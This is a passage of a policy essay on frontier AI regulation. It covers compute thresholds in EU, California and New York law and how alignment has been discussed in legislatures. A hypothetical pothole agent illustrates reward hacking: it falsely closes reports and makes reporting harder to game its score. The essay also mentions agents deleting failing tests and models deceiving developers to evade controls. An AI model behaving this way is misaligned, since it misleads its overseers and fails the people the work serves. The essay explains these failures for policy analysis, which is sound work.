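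Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is weak evidence that it would mainly benefit incumbents, because OpenAI gave up the idea rather easily. He may have meant what he said and then changed his mind, or the company may have come to expect more cost than protection from a licence, especially as Chinese competitors would not need an American one to train their models. The fixed cost of a licence is stronger evidence, and legislators can reduce that cost.

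### Voluntary access in Washington

The US government now tests models before release, but not under any of these bills. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their red-team results, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. It includes an explicit statement that it does not create a licensing requirement.

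Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the administration's voluntary testing works in practice as a licensing system. The Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this, a company may decide that it can't safely refuse a voluntary test.

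A company may still legally release a model without offering it for testing, so this is not strictly a licence. But the argument is persuasive about how companies are likely to behave, because a request from officials who can shut down a product by other means has much the same effect as a requirement.

Officials can act quickly under an informal system and adapt it as models change, which is harder with a statute. But the system lacks most of the protections a company could expect under a licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic can at least ask the officials they already deal with what a model has to do to pass. A start-up about to release its first frontier model would have no published rules and perhaps no official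 to ask, so the informal system may protect incumbents more than the licence that Altman asked for in 2023 would have.

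## Computing power as the test of which models are covered

Legislators who want to test, license or shut down only the most advanced AI models have to specify which models those are. Most have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Statutes use this measure in its technical sense, but the best-known thresholds seem to have come mainly from researchers, officials and negotiators. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of the year's most capable models fell below the threshold that California and New York had chosen.

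### Counting the operations

Computers do most of this arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values, so engineers count floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

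Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, requires an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶.

An inspector could check the answer against the hardware. If the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40 per cent of that capacity went into useful work, the training would take about 65 days. If the cloud bill covered 200 days, the inspector would need an explanation for the difference.

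Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those parameters. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula leaves out, because the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them.

### The thresholds side by side

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty, with a lower figure of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. (The Commission uses 10²³ for something else, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations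 for general purpose AI models* (2025).)

California and New York kept the 10²⁶ threshold but changed the accompanying financial test. SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied only if training also cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dropped the cost test and reserved most duties for developers with high revenue. New York's RAISE Act began with a cost test, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Its 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

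| Text | Wording of the threshold | Cost or revenue test | Later fine-tuning | Smaller models trained on a larger one's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 (law) | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", above 10²⁵ | None | Counts towards the total | Generating the training data counts (Recital 111) |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | "computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
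| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Same words as the executive order | Training cost above $100 million | Makes a new covered model at 3 × 10²⁵ and more than $10 million | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 (law) | Same words as the executive order | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Counts towards the total | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since replaced) | More than 10²⁶ "computational operations" | Training cost above $100 million | No separate test | Covered if the compute cost more than $5 million |
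| RAISE Act as amended (law, takes effect 1 January 2027) | Same threshold as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Counts towards the total | Not mentioned |

The EU's figure creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the figure as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). In California, 10²⁶ operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so no official can extend the law to a model trained with fewer, however dangerous it is.

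The American wording is more careful than Article 51 of the EU AI Act because it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Chips can do some training arithmetic on integers, and Article 51, read literally, leaves those operations out. The omission is probably unimportant because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities.

When a law has a cost test as well as a compute test, falling prices can exempt a model that meets the compute test. At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip like the ones above does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $140 million, and SB 1047 would have covered the model. At $1.35 an hour the same model costs about $95 million, and the bill would not have applied to it.

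The revenue test has a different gap. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing could train the largest model in the world without becoming a "large frontier developer". It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about the model, but it would not need a safety framework.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

SB 1047 had to set when responsibility passed from a model's original developer to someone who trained it further. One version set the threshold at 25 per cent of the original training compute. Committee amendments in June 2024 changed it to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a later version added the $10 million cost test.

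In its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to that point. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one 75-millionth of the number used in its original training. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how far someone has changed a model's behaviour, although it is a reasonable guide to how much work went into the model.

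SB 53 counts the computing power used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward a model's total, along with the original training. A start-up that slightly fine-tunes a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations therefore has a frontier model. But it probably isn't a frontier developer, because the definition requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. In the EU, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

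Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is harder to handle. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a frontier model with 2 trillion parameters generates 3 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10²³ operations. Generating the text takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵, at two operations per parameter for each token.

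The small model exceeds the EU's threshold if the count includes the computing power used to generate its training text, as Recital 111 says it should. It is far below California's threshold either way. New York's original text contained the only American provision written to address distillation, but legislators replaced it with California's definition in the 2026 amendment, just as efficient small models were becoming more capable. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the two states' thresholds as identical.

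### Where the figures came from

At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman said that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. He didn't propose a threshold, but said it might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. He thought a list of capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible threshold. The White House used the same figure in October. It may have taken the figure from the paper, but officials who wanted to cover only the next generation of models could also have chosen it independently. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁶ was the next power of ten.

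The White House order's influence on California is clearer. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, repeats the order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and closely follows its definition of a large computing cluster, including networking of more than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The bill's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at the same wording and figures independently.

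The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act contained no compute threshold. The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations emerged from closed negotiations at the end of that year. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it was intended to capture the most advanced models, which at the time were GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others.

When the Assembly committee examined the threshold in 2024, its footnotes on the subject cited an investment firm's blog post, Article 51, leaked details of GPT-4 posted on Twitter and OpenAI's documentation. SB 53 credits "testimony from legislative hearings on artificial intelligence" and the governor's expert report with showing how far AI capabilities had advanced. That explains why the Legislature acted, but not why it chose 10²⁶. Witnesses may have helped to make compute a familiar idea, but a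 research paper, an executive order and a negotiated text best explain the numbers.

### Claude models below the line

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training.

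Kaplan objected to relying on pretraining loss alone, arguing that later training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

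But that doesn't bring the 2026 models over the threshold. backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had confirmed its figures already include reinforcement learning. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

SB 53 covers developers as well as models, so training one large model could be enough to make a company subject to the Act. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then trains Model B from scratch with 6 × 10²⁵, and B is better at everything, including breaking into computers. Training A makes the company a large frontier developer, but few of the resulting duties apply to B. The safety framework and release reports have to cover only "frontier models", which B is not. The company is "encouraged,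 but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving B. Even a false statement about the catastrophic risk from B may not break the law, because the Act defines catastrophic risk as coming from a frontier model.

If the company had made B by training A further, A's computing total would count toward B's and all these duties would apply. A company that had never trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under these provisions. The Legislature partly foresaw the problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. But B comes from a large company and is ahead of the frontier models that the law covers.

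The disclosure has less effect in the EU, because B is well above 10²⁵. Some of the Claude models may be below 10²⁵, since Anthropic said many had used considerably less than 10²⁶. The Commission would then have to classify them by their capabilities, which takes more work than applying a presumption.

According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have been enough in California, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or very large losses. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

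### The case for compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. An earlier version of SB 1047 exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it had any. The committee removed the exemption but kept the compute threshold.

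Experts are also less likely to disagree about a model's training compute than about its capabilities. Two experts can disagree about whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but they should get similar answers when they multiply chips by hours, provided they can see the records. McCandlish said that laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A journalist who used the public estimates could easily have concluded, wrongly, that SB 53 covered a Claude model.

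The main objection is that efficiency gains erode any fixed threshold. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in a Taiwanese newspaper. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given capability, the amount needed after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year (g = 3), a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028. At that rate, cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset about two years of progress.

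A compute threshold can also cover too many models. The Assembly committee warned in 2024 that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might prove harmless, and that regulators could waste time on them once much larger models existed. It also thought a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be able to cause critical harm. Compute therefore works better for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding which are dangerous. The EU combines a presumption with a power to classify other models, which suits that use better than California's fixed definition.

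### Who can change the figure

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of "algorithmic improvements". Recital 111 calls the figure an "initial threshold". The threshold was still 10²⁵ after the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026.

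Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce replace its compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute thresholds from 2027, but apart from inflation adjustments, only the Legislature could have changed its $100 million cost test. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust the bill's scope, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Under the final law, only the Legislature can do so.

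New York's law lets a new state office make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the statute itself sets the 10²⁶ threshold, and an agency can't normally override a statutory definition by rule, so the legislature would probably have to make any change to the threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic already publishes much of what the law would require.

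Lowering the compute threshold is the simplest fix, but legislators would have to keep doing it. SB 1047 as first introduced had a more durable test, which also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. California could instead keep using compute to decide which developers are covered, and extend their duties to any of their models that match their own frontier models in tests before release. That would cover Model B, but not a similar model from a company that had never crossed the compute threshold.

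California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The statute, reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires it to favour tests that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a compute test early and simply, and outsiders could verify the result if developers published their totals. The department accepted public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it must also assess recent evidence, so it can still take the disclosure into account.

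## Alignment: whether a system pursues the intended goal

Alignment is the extent to which a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend. A compute threshold measures how much computation went into a model, not its alignment. Witnesses described alignment to legislators several times between 2016 and 2023, often under another name. The word now appears twice in the EU's AI Act, once in a recital and once in a list of documentation.

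### Paying an agent to close reports

Suppose a county council assigns an AI agent 1,000 new pothole reports a week. The council wants the holes filled, but the agent scores one point for each report it closes within seven days. If the agent sends out repair crews, they fill every hole but finish only 600 on time, so it gets 600 points a week.

The software also lets the agent close a report as "no fault found". The agent does this to every report and gets 1,000 points in the first week without filling a hole. Half the residents report the same hole again a week later, which gives the agent more reports to close. The weekly total n levels off at 2,000 points, where n = 1,000 + 0.5n.

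When the council notices the false closures, it deducts two points for every repeat report, so actual repairs now score higher than false closures. But if the agent also makes residents open an account and upload three photographs, only one in 20 reports the problem again, and false closures once more score higher than repairs.

| What the agent does | Holes filled each week | Points under the first score | Points after the deduction |
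|---|---|---|---|
| Sends repair crews | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Closes reports without repairs | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Closes reports without repairs and makes reporting harder | 0 | 1,053 | 947 |

The council specified its goal badly, and researchers call the agent's behaviour reward hacking. Each correction helps only against tricks that somebody has thought of.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from good training data. Suppose an engineer scores the agent correctly, giving points only when it sends crews to the deepest holes first. In every training town, the deepest holes happen to be on the busiest roads, so the agent learns to send crews to busy roads and gets a perfect score. In a rural county, it then efficiently sends crews to hairline cracks on the main road while a deep hole on a quiet lane breaks axles. The agent is still competent but pursues a goal nobody intended, whereas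 a classifier confused by fog makes mistakes that look random.

Misuse is also different from misalignment. If a councillor tells the agent to repair only streets where most residents voted for his party, and it does, the agent has pursued its user's goal faithfully, and aligning it more closely with him would make the problem worse.

### Asimov's laws in two parliaments

The specification problem came up in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, when Jim Dowd asked whether something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could be "codified and engineered" (Q52). In Asimov's science fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

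Rob Buckingham called Asimov's laws "awesome" and pointed out that the stories explore how they break down. Dowd raised the laws again at Q53. He described them as "hierarchical programming", with a complete ban on harm at the top and everything else secondary, and asked whether engineers could build that. Philip Nelson replied that a research council workshop had replaced the laws with five other principles. The session then ended without anyone answering Dowd's question.

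Ranking the rules does not define the words in them. A robot that follows the first law strictly must choose the action least likely to lead to harm, and can consider its orders only if two actions tie. Suppose the council orders a robotic repair van to the high street. The chance that someone gets hurt is 2.1 in a million if it goes and 2.0 in a million if it stays in the depot, so it stays. Exact ties almost never occur, so the van would hardly ever obey an order.

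An engineer could tell the van to ignore risks below, say, one in 100,000. It would then go to the high street, but the engineer would have had to choose that number because the laws don't contain one. Someone must also decide whether a bruise, a lost job or a surgeon's incision counts as harm. The ban on inaction is even harder to specify, because the van could always be helping someone instead of filling holes.

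This objection has become a little weaker since 2016. A language model trained on a huge amount of human writing can usually classify a cut as acceptable in surgery but not in a street fight, without an engineer listing the cases. But a model that correctly identifies what people mean by "harm" may still cause it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators in July 2023 that his company trained its models on a written list of principles, but added that "it doesn't mean the model will follow the principles" (Tech Policy Press's transcript).

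The European Parliament gave a better answer to Dowd's question in its robotics resolution of February 2017. An opening paragraph says Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, since the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". The workshop principles Nelson mentioned also put the duties on people. This is sensible as law, because a court can hold a manufacturer responsible but not a robot. The manufacturer still faces the engineering problem Dowd asked about.

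### Five concrete problems

Chris Green, a Conservative member, came closest to the researchers' own question. At Q73 he said people would want "a value alignment in some way" between a system and their moral codes, and asked how anyone would design it. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that many of the people worried about the long-term effects of AI were working on this but were still building research agendas. At Q82 he added that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that nobody should assume it was easy.

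One of those agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared four weeks later. Its lead author was Amodei, then at Google. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot to set out five research problems, which apply equally well to the pothole agent.

| Problem | Example | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | A crew closes the only road to the hospital to fill a hole | Indirectly, in Stuart Russell's evidence on social media, July 2023 |
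| Avoiding reward hacking | The agent closes reports without repairs | Russell's evidence on badly specified objectives, July 2023 |
| Scalable oversight: supervising a system when people can check only a little of its work | An engineer can inspect 20 repairs out of 1,000 | Amodei's answer on low-paid workers, July 2023 |
| Safe exploration | The agent tries an untested filler on a motorway bridge | The committee's note of its visit to DeepMind, June 2016 |
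| Robustness to distributional shift | An agent trained in summer has to work in snow | Eric Horvitz's Senate evidence, 2016, and Article 15 of the AI Act |

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited the paper in paragraph 42 of its October report, directly after mentioning the "kill switch". It described the paper as an examination of "potential AI safety challenges" and of how to engineer systems that operate safely and reliably. This description is accurate but does not name any of the challenges. Paragraph 72 lists the issues that needed monitoring, including bias, privacy and safety, but omits alignment. A committee member had asked about value alignment and a witness had explained why it mattered, but the committee ignored both in its conclusions. It did keep part of the idea in paragraph 39, on verification, where it wrote that AI should operate "as intended".

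In Washington that November, the paper received even less attention. Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had worked with Stanford, Berkeley and Google on "a roadmap for safety research", and gave the paper's title. On safety, he recommended that a government committee meet companies to follow the progress of AI. Horvitz's statement also cited the paper, but neither witness told the senators what the five problems were.

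Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), only robustness to distributional shift has become a recognisable legal duty. It is also the easiest to test, since an engineer can collect examples of conditions missing from the training data, such as photographs of snow. Side effects and reward hacking are harder to test for because they depend on what the developer forgot to include in the system's objective.

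### "An extremely long way away"

The 2016 witnesses also gave the politicians a reason to put off dealing with alignment. Nick Jennings told the Commons committee that general AI, the kind in films, was "an extremely long way away" (Q1). When Graham Stringer asked whether machines might get out of control, Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime" (Q20). Buckingham and Stephen Muggleton agreed that the prospect was remote. When Stringer pressed them on the more distant future, Nelson said only that it was hard to predict.

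Cotton-Barratt told the committee that, in surveys, AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s (Q54). The 10 per cent figure mattered more for legislators, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But he also advised members against trying to settle the long-term questions in law, and suggested they check that any rules they made would still work if systems became much more powerful (Q57). The committee recommended nothing on alignment, which was partly in line with this advice from its most worried witness.

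He said at Q68 that research should start anyway because AI's effects might be so large. With most other technologies, he said, it is better to wait, because the work gets easier once there is something to study.

At the Senate hearing in November, Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. He said in his written statement that advanced AI had seemed just around the corner for decades, and asked the government to invest in monitoring and forecasting it.

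The lower end of Brockman's range was November 2026. His co-founder had already narrowed the range considerably in 2025. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) recalled Brockman's estimate and told the same Senate committee that OpenAI was now confident of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, though he admitted that AGI was "a weakly defined term". According to Digg, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in November 2026 put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 per cent.

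Some forecasters have changed their estimates less. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Those dates look similar to Cotton-Barratt's, although the milestone is different and may be more demanding.

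The dispute over dates matters less for alignment than it did in 2016, when Jennings and Buckingham were answering questions about *The Terminator*. Companies now sell agents that sometimes pursue the wrong goal, for example by deleting failing tests instead of fixing the software.

### Altman's worst fear

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal misunderstood Sam Altman's warning about superhuman machine intelligence. He quoted Altman's earlier description of it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs. Blumenthal said that effect was his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was (Tech Policy Press's transcript).

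Blumenthal had tentatively misread the sentence as a warning about unemployment. It came from a 2015 blog post in which Altman explained that a very capable machine could be dangerous without being evil, because it might destroy people while pursuing some other goal. This is the pothole agent's problem on a much larger scale.

Altman did not correct him. He answered at length about employment, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better. Christina Montgomery of IBM then talked about training workers. Gary Marcus said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, "and he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

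When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman this time said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention goals. The questioning then passed to Josh Hawley, who went on to ask about elections.

Blumenthal made the mistake, but Altman had two chances to correct it and was the person best placed to do so. He may have thought that extinction would sound absurd in a Senate hearing or distract from rules for the models that existed then. Calling GPT-4 a tool was also reasonable, since it was a chatbot that mostly just answered questions. But the head of the leading AI company left senators with the impression that the danger was either unemployment or something too vague to legislate about.

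Marcus had described alignment in his opening statement without using the word. He said that people more or less agreed on the values they wanted AI systems to honour, such as privacy and safety, but that current systems were "not in line with these values".

### What three witnesses explained in July

Yoshua Bengio testified to the same subcommittee ten weeks later, on 25 July 2023. He repeated Altman's remark about the technology going wrong and explained how it might happen, which Altman had not done. He said that people could use AI for harmful ends, or that a system could develop strategies "misaligned with our values and norms" without anyone intending it.

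Bengio named four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems are aligned, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. In his spoken evidence he defined alignment as ensuring that systems "act as intended in agreement with our values and norms". The written definition, from Bengio (2023), keeps the phrase "act as intended" but omits values and norms. It also includes limiting the damage when AIs don't act as intended, and banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe".

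Russell called bad specification the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. As a modern example, he said social media companies had trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms had learned to do this by manipulating users and polarising societies.

Russell's example of a click-maximising system manipulating people is plausible but less well documented than it sounded. Later in the hearing, he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that his group had spent three years negotiating with a large platform for data to study such effects, but the platform withdrew. Without that data, he could explain why such a system might manipulate people but could not show the senators how much manipulation had occurred.

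Russell added in writing that language models have a different problem, because nobody gives them a goal such as checkmate. They learn to imitate people's writing, and people write to persuade, sell or seduce. He thought a model might pick up these purposes as separate "modes" that something in a conversation could switch on. He cited the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that declared its love to a *New York Times* journalist and urged him to leave his wife. The goals need not be consistent, so a model might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

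This is closer to a wrongly learned goal than to a bad specification, since the training succeeded in teaching the model to write like people. Russell did not claim to have proved that the model had learned a goal. A model could also produce pages of romantic text without pursuing any goal, because such conversations usually continue that way.

Amodei concentrated on misuse. His main worry for the next two or three years was that models would help people make biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous systems somewhat later. He also described Anthropic's main alignment method, constitutional AI, in which a model checks its own answers against written principles during training.

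The senators' best question on alignment followed from this, although Hawley meant it as a question about corporate power. He asked whether Anthropic also told its model not to help massive companies make a profit. He said he was glad that Amodei wanted ethical models, but that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder", and that Google might consider it perfectly ethical to hold people's attention for as long as possible.

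Hawley's point also applies to Russell's example. Russell treated clicks as a specification mistake, a poor substitute for what the companies really wanted. If he was right, the remedy is a better score. But if a company wanted clicks because they sell advertising, its algorithm was well aligned with the company and badly aligned with everyone else. Engineers can't fix that problem, because the people choosing the score are satisfied with it.

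Hawley later brought up the Kenyan workers whom an OpenAI contractor had paid less than $4 an hour to read violent and abusive text. Amodei replied that constitutional AI reduced the need for such work, because one copy of a model could help to train another. Constitutional AI is an approach to scalable oversight, the third of the five problems in his paper. The senators heard about it as a labour issue, and nobody asked how to tell whether the supervising copy was itself aligned.

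No senator asked Bengio what he meant by alignment either. Blumenthal had clearly learned something since May, and his concern was no longer jobs. He opened by saying that an AI might cause a disaster through "mistakes not malign intention", and later spoke of a superhuman AI that might decide by itself to poison Washington's water supply. That second example is closer to a malicious machine in a film than to a system that poisons people while pursuing a careless instruction.

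The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 did not address alignment, but a Senate forum that December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, described it as the eighth in a bipartisan series and thanked the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues for inviting him. Bengio also took part, and in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* he reminded the senators that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

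### A model that refuses an order

At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, a member feared that AI models might refuse military orders on moral grounds. This raises a question Hawley had touched on: whose intentions should a system follow when they conflict? Bengio's spoken definition rests on the assumption that acting as intended and acting in agreement with people's values coincide, but they may not when a model refuses an order on moral grounds.

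Suppose an officer tells a model to plan a strike on a bridge, and it refuses. If the developer trained it to refuse all such requests, the model is aligned with its developer but not with its user, and the armed forces should have found this out before they bought it. If the developer meant to block only attacks on civilians, but the model learned to refuse anything that mentions explosives, then it learned the wrong goal. That is an ordinary alignment failure, and more training might fix it. If the bridge is full of refugees and the order is plainly illegal, a soldier would have a duty to refuse, and many people would want the model to refuse too.

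A law that required military models to obey every order would deal with the first two cases but make the third worse. Congress could instead require developers to tell the armed forces what their models will refuse, and require tests on both lawful and unlawful orders.

Members of Parliament had considered a similar machine ten years earlier and were less alarmed. Green asked at Q71 whether people would be more comfortable with AI that restrained them, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Richard Moyes, who campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, imagined a weapon that deactivated itself if it detected a red cross on the roof of a nearby vehicle. He said he would struggle to find a moral problem with that, but he warned of "slippery slope issues". Part of the difference is that a commander can know in advance that a weapon will stop for a red cross, but may not know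 what a language model will object to.

### Recital 110 and Annex XI

The EU's AI Act mentions alignment in Recital 110, which describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models. It says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", alongside deliberate misuse, weapons and cyberattacks. This is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and the recital distinguishes misalignment from misuse. The wording comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the British government's AI summit in November 2023, a month before negotiators settled the Act.

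Recitals create no duties, and the EU Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that they cannot justify departing from the articles of a law. The Commission therefore can't fine a company under Recital 110 for having a misaligned model. The recital matters only as a guide to interpreting the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a provider left misalignment out of its assessment and argued that it wasn't a systemic risk, the Commission could cite the recital as a strong argument that Article 55 covers misalignment.

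Annex XI, which is binding, also uses the word. It requires providers of these models to describe, where applicable, their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment means a stage of training. In the most common method, people rank a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Russell told the senators that this reduced how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers, "although not to zero".

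The annex changes the meaning of "alignment" from a property of a model to a procedure meant to produce that property. Engineers also use the word this way. The council's software supplier could give a complete and accurate description of how it had "aligned" the pothole agent, even while the agent went on closing reports without repairs.

American legislators have come closer to the concept of alignment, though without using the term. Under the pending AI Kill Switch Act, a system's pursuit of an unintended goal could justify an order to shut it down, but only after the system had shown this behaviour.

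### Whether the law has to wait for a measurement

One argument against going further is that a law cannot require alignment until someone can measure it. Amodei gave senators the basis for this argument in July 2023, when he said that regulators' rules would all be "a rubber stamp" if they couldn't detect a danger.

Measuring alignment is harder than measuring a failure rate. Suppose the pothole agent's developers think there is a one in ten chance that it has learned to favour busy roads instead of deep holes. They test it in 500 more towns, and it makes the right choice every time. How much should this reassure them? By Bayes' rule:

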